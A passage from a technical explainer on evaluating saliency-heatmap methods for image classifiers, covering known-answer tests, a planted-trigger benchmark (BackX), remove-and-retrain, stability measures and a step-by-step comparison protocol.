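
Because a norm adds up squares, these figures are not shares of brightness. A heatmap of uniform brightness would score the square root of 0.24, or 49%. Eigen-CAM, which ignores the class, did no better. Grad-CAM did much better but still highlighted an object that could not have affected the output. Results were similar on images made with a generative model.

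The fault comes from giving each feature map a single weight. If the later layers use a map's upper cells and ignore its lower ones, one weight cannot represent the difference. Ablation-CAM, which removes feature maps, and Score-CAM, which masks the photograph, do not fix this because they also give each map one weight. This should not cause the fault at the last convolutional layer of a network with global average pooling and one linear layer.

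HiResCAM's zero is a strong result that the masking tests failed to predict. On an ordinary VGG-16, Cai measured an average drop of 25.07% for HiResCAM and 22.67% for Grad-CAM, where lower is better. Grad-CAM also did better on increase in confidence and average drop in deletion, so choosing by these three measures would have favored the method that highlights unseen parts of the image.

However, neither known-answer test detects missing evidence. A heatmap can pass by leaving the disconnected region dark, even if it also leaves real evidence dark. The plain gradient of the saturated pair would pass because it is zero for both inputs. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot check how a method divides credit within the connected photograph.

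### Planted backdoors

A planted backdoor supplies evidence that certainly did influence the score. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, use one for a benchmark called BackX:

1. Add a small pattern, the trigger, to some training images, label them all with a target class, and train the network on them.
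2. Give the network an image with the trigger, and compute a heatmap for the target class.
3. Replace the highest-ranked pixels with those of the same image without the trigger.
4. Check whether the network still predicts the target class, and how much of the trigger the replacement covered.

The third step leaves no black patches in the image, because every replacement pixel comes from the original photograph. The partly restored image lies between two images that the network handles normally. The benchmark also keeps the network fixed after step 1, whereas a retraining test changes it.

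Yang and colleagues also check the scores of both classes. A good heatmap should lower the logit of the target class and restore that of the original class. This check guards against methods that only find the pixels to which the target's score is most sensitive.

In tests on ResNet-18, pixel gradients and path methods such as integrated gradients generally did better than CAM methods, and path methods were the most consistent across datasets. CAM methods did better when explaining probabilities than logits, while path methods did better with logits, though the difference shrank as the number of classes grew. Pixel gradients did well only when their absolute values were used.

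These results partly reflect the heatmaps' resolution. A trigger can be smaller than one cell of a coarse feature map, so even perfect channel weights would produce a blob larger than the trigger. The comparison is therefore better evidence of how pixel maps differ from coarse maps than of which CAM method has better weights. The network also may not use every pixel of the trigger. If half of the trigger is enough, a faithful heatmap might highlight only that half and score lower for omitting the rest.

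One could adapt the test slightly for redundancy by training the network with two triggers in different corners, either of which is enough for the target class, and then showing it images that contain both. A heatmap that highlights only one trigger has missed evidence, and if it highlights neither, the cause is probably saturation. To confirm that the triggers are interchangeable, one could include training images with each trigger alone and check that each produces the target class by itself.

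### Retraining the network

Retraining addresses the problem of strange images by including them in the training data. In remove and retrain (ROAR), which Hooker and colleagues introduced in 2019, the software deletes the highest-ranked pixels from every image in the dataset and trains a new network on what is left. If the heatmaps ranked the most important pixels highest, the new network should be inaccurate. Deleting the pixels that popular methods ranked highest often reduced accuracy less than deleting pixels at random.

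Cai and colleagues reassessed this result in a paper for the 2026 AAAI conference. They reproduced it for plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients on three small datasets, with 90% of the pixels removed. They explain much of it by the sign of the attributions. Deleting pixels from the highest value down leaves those with strongly negative values in place, and these may still contain a lot of information about the class.

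A feature that supports the class can still have a negative attribution, as the long muzzle did in the earlier cat and dog network. If deletion removes the stripes but leaves features of this kind, a new network can learn to rely mainly on the remaining features. Its accuracy then stays high, so the heatmap appears to have failed.

Redundancy has a similar effect. Suppose the original network recognises cats by their ears and ignores their tails. A faithful heatmap highlights the ears, deletion removes them, and the new network learns to recognise cats by their tails. The test then penalises the heatmap for leaving out the tail, even though the original network never used it.

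Cai and colleagues therefore prefer the test mentioned earlier, which keeps the highest-ranked pixels, deletes the others and fine-tunes only the classification head. High accuracy means the heatmap highlighted useful evidence. Fine-tuning with a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training epochs was about 100 times as fast as full retraining.

A complementary version removes the pixels with the largest absolute attributions and again fine-tunes only the head. The area between the two accuracy curves gives a single figure, which is larger for a better ranking. On ImageNet the results were:

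| Method | ResNet-50 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 2.84 | −5.02 |
| SmoothGrad | 9.58 | 14.43 |
| Gradient times input | 13.04 | 2.14 |
| Integrated gradients | 21.50 | 3.31 |
| Expected gradients (random training images as baselines) | 20.73 | 15.59 |
| Integrated gradients with added noise | 30.07 | 30.05 |

For ResNet-50, this supports averaging gradients along a path over using the gradient at one point. Both halves of the test are necessary. Removing the most relevant pixels can reveal that a heatmap missed the second of two sufficient regions, while keeping only those pixels cannot, because the first region is enough for high accuracy.

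One part of the argument for the new test is circular. Cai and colleagues expected on theoretical grounds that integrated gradients would beat SmoothGrad, and that SmoothGrad would beat the plain gradient. They count the test's agreement with this order as evidence for the test, so the same results are not independent proof that integrated gradients is more faithful. They also did not test CAM methods, so their results do not show which channel weights are best.

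### Stability

A heatmap is hard to trust if it changes completely when a little noise is added to the image. To measure stability, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, computed the structural similarity between the heatmaps of clean and slightly noisy images. They also computed relative output stability, which measures how much the heatmap changes relative to the logits; lower values are better.

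One study compared ordinary training with adversarial training, in which the network learns from images altered to mislead it. Adversarial training made the heatmaps more similar under noise but worsened their relative output stability, a score where lower is better. For plain gradients on ImageNette, the score rose from 2.74 to 2.88. Adding a layer that blurs the network's feature maps brought it back down to 2.77.

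The rise may overstate the harm. The measure is relative to the change in the logits, and adversarial training is meant to make a network's output change less, so the figure can rise even if the heatmap changes no more than before. The training also reduced accuracy on ordinary ImageNette photographs from 96.3% to 70.8%, and to 66.6% with the blurring layer.

In a study, 65 participants found the heatmaps from the blurred networks more sufficient and trustworthy. That is a reason to prefer these heatmaps for display, but people cannot tell from a heatmap whether the network used the regions it highlights. Testing a heatmap's stability cannot establish this either, for the reasons given in the discussion of explanation shift.

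### Choosing a method for each image

No method scores best on every photograph, so computing several heatmaps and keeping the one with the best score has some appeal, but it is also risky. In one example from Poppi and colleagues, a photograph of a tricycle on VGG-16, Score-CAM had an ADCC of 79.6 and Grad-CAM only 17.4, mainly because Grad-CAM's average drop was 93%. In another, a plate of carbonara on ResNet-50, Grad-CAM scored higher, with 92.2 against Score-CAM's 84.8.

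In the second case, the average drop was zero for every method and the coherency scores were all high. Selecting a method automatically by ADCC would have picked Grad-CAM because its bright area was smaller, but a smaller bright area is not evidence that the network ignored the rest of the plate.

Choosing the highest of several scores also overstates the result, because part of each score is luck. If an adaptive method picks its heatmap by average drop, a fair evaluation has to use a different measure, such as deletion with another replacement value or a planted trigger. It is safer to choose a method based on the measured fault, which doesn't require the heatmap's own test score. If the network has a linear ending, Grad-CAM from the logit already divides the score exactly at the last layer. If the logit levels off early on the path plot for the chosen layer, a path average or DeepLIFT is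 worth trying.

### A protocol

The following procedure compares a remedy with the heatmap it is meant to improve, on the same network and the same images.

1. **Hold everything else constant.** Use the same layer, the same side of its activation function, the same class score and the same target class for both methods. Recompute the older method's results instead of copying them from another paper.

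2. **Include controls.** Add heatmaps with random channel weights, a fixed disc in the centre, and the old heatmap blurred until it is as smooth as the new one. If the blurred version gains as much as the remedy, smoothing is enough to explain the gain. Also compute the new heatmap for a class that is absent from the image.

3. **Compare equal areas.** Keep or delete the same number of pixels for every method. Otherwise a heatmap that covers more of the image has an advantage on average drop and a more compact one has an advantage on ADCC.

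4. **Remove regions singly and together.** Choose two regions A and B that either heatmap highlights, and measure the drop in the logit each time:

   overlap = drop(A and B) − drop(A) − drop(B)

For the saturated pair at (1, 1), this is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. A clearly positive value suggests that the regions can replace each other, so a complete heatmap should show both. A negative value suggests that the network needs them together. If the changes in logits and log-odds disagree, the results should include both.

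5. **Vary the replacement.** Repeat the deletions with black, grey, blurred and random pixels. An improvement that appears with only one of them probably depends on the artificial image. For feature maps, compare zero with each map's average.

6. **Run a test with a known answer.** Disconnect part of the image to look for false credit, and plant two interchangeable triggers to look for missing credit. Both require changing a copy of the network, so they test the method on that type of network and not the individual heatmap.

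7. **Split the results by fault.** Measure α*, the point at which the logit has completed 90% of its rise, at the layer that the heatmap uses. Divide the images into groups with low and high α*, and again into groups with small and large overlap from step 4. Report the average difference between the two methods in each group, with its uncertainty.

The last step is to check whether an improvement came from the remedy's intended effect. A remedy for saturation should help most on images where α* is low and make little difference where the logit rises evenly. If it raises the insertion score by 0.05 in both groups, the gain probably comes from something else, such as a larger bright area. A network with a linear ending provides a further control. Its α* at the last feature maps is 0.9 for every image, so any gain in that network needs another explanation. A remedy for redundancy should likewise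 help most where the overlap is large. Deleting image regions cannot reveal overlap between copies of a feature map that are active in the same cells. Testing for that overlap requires splitting a map into copies inside the network and checking that the heatmap stays the same.
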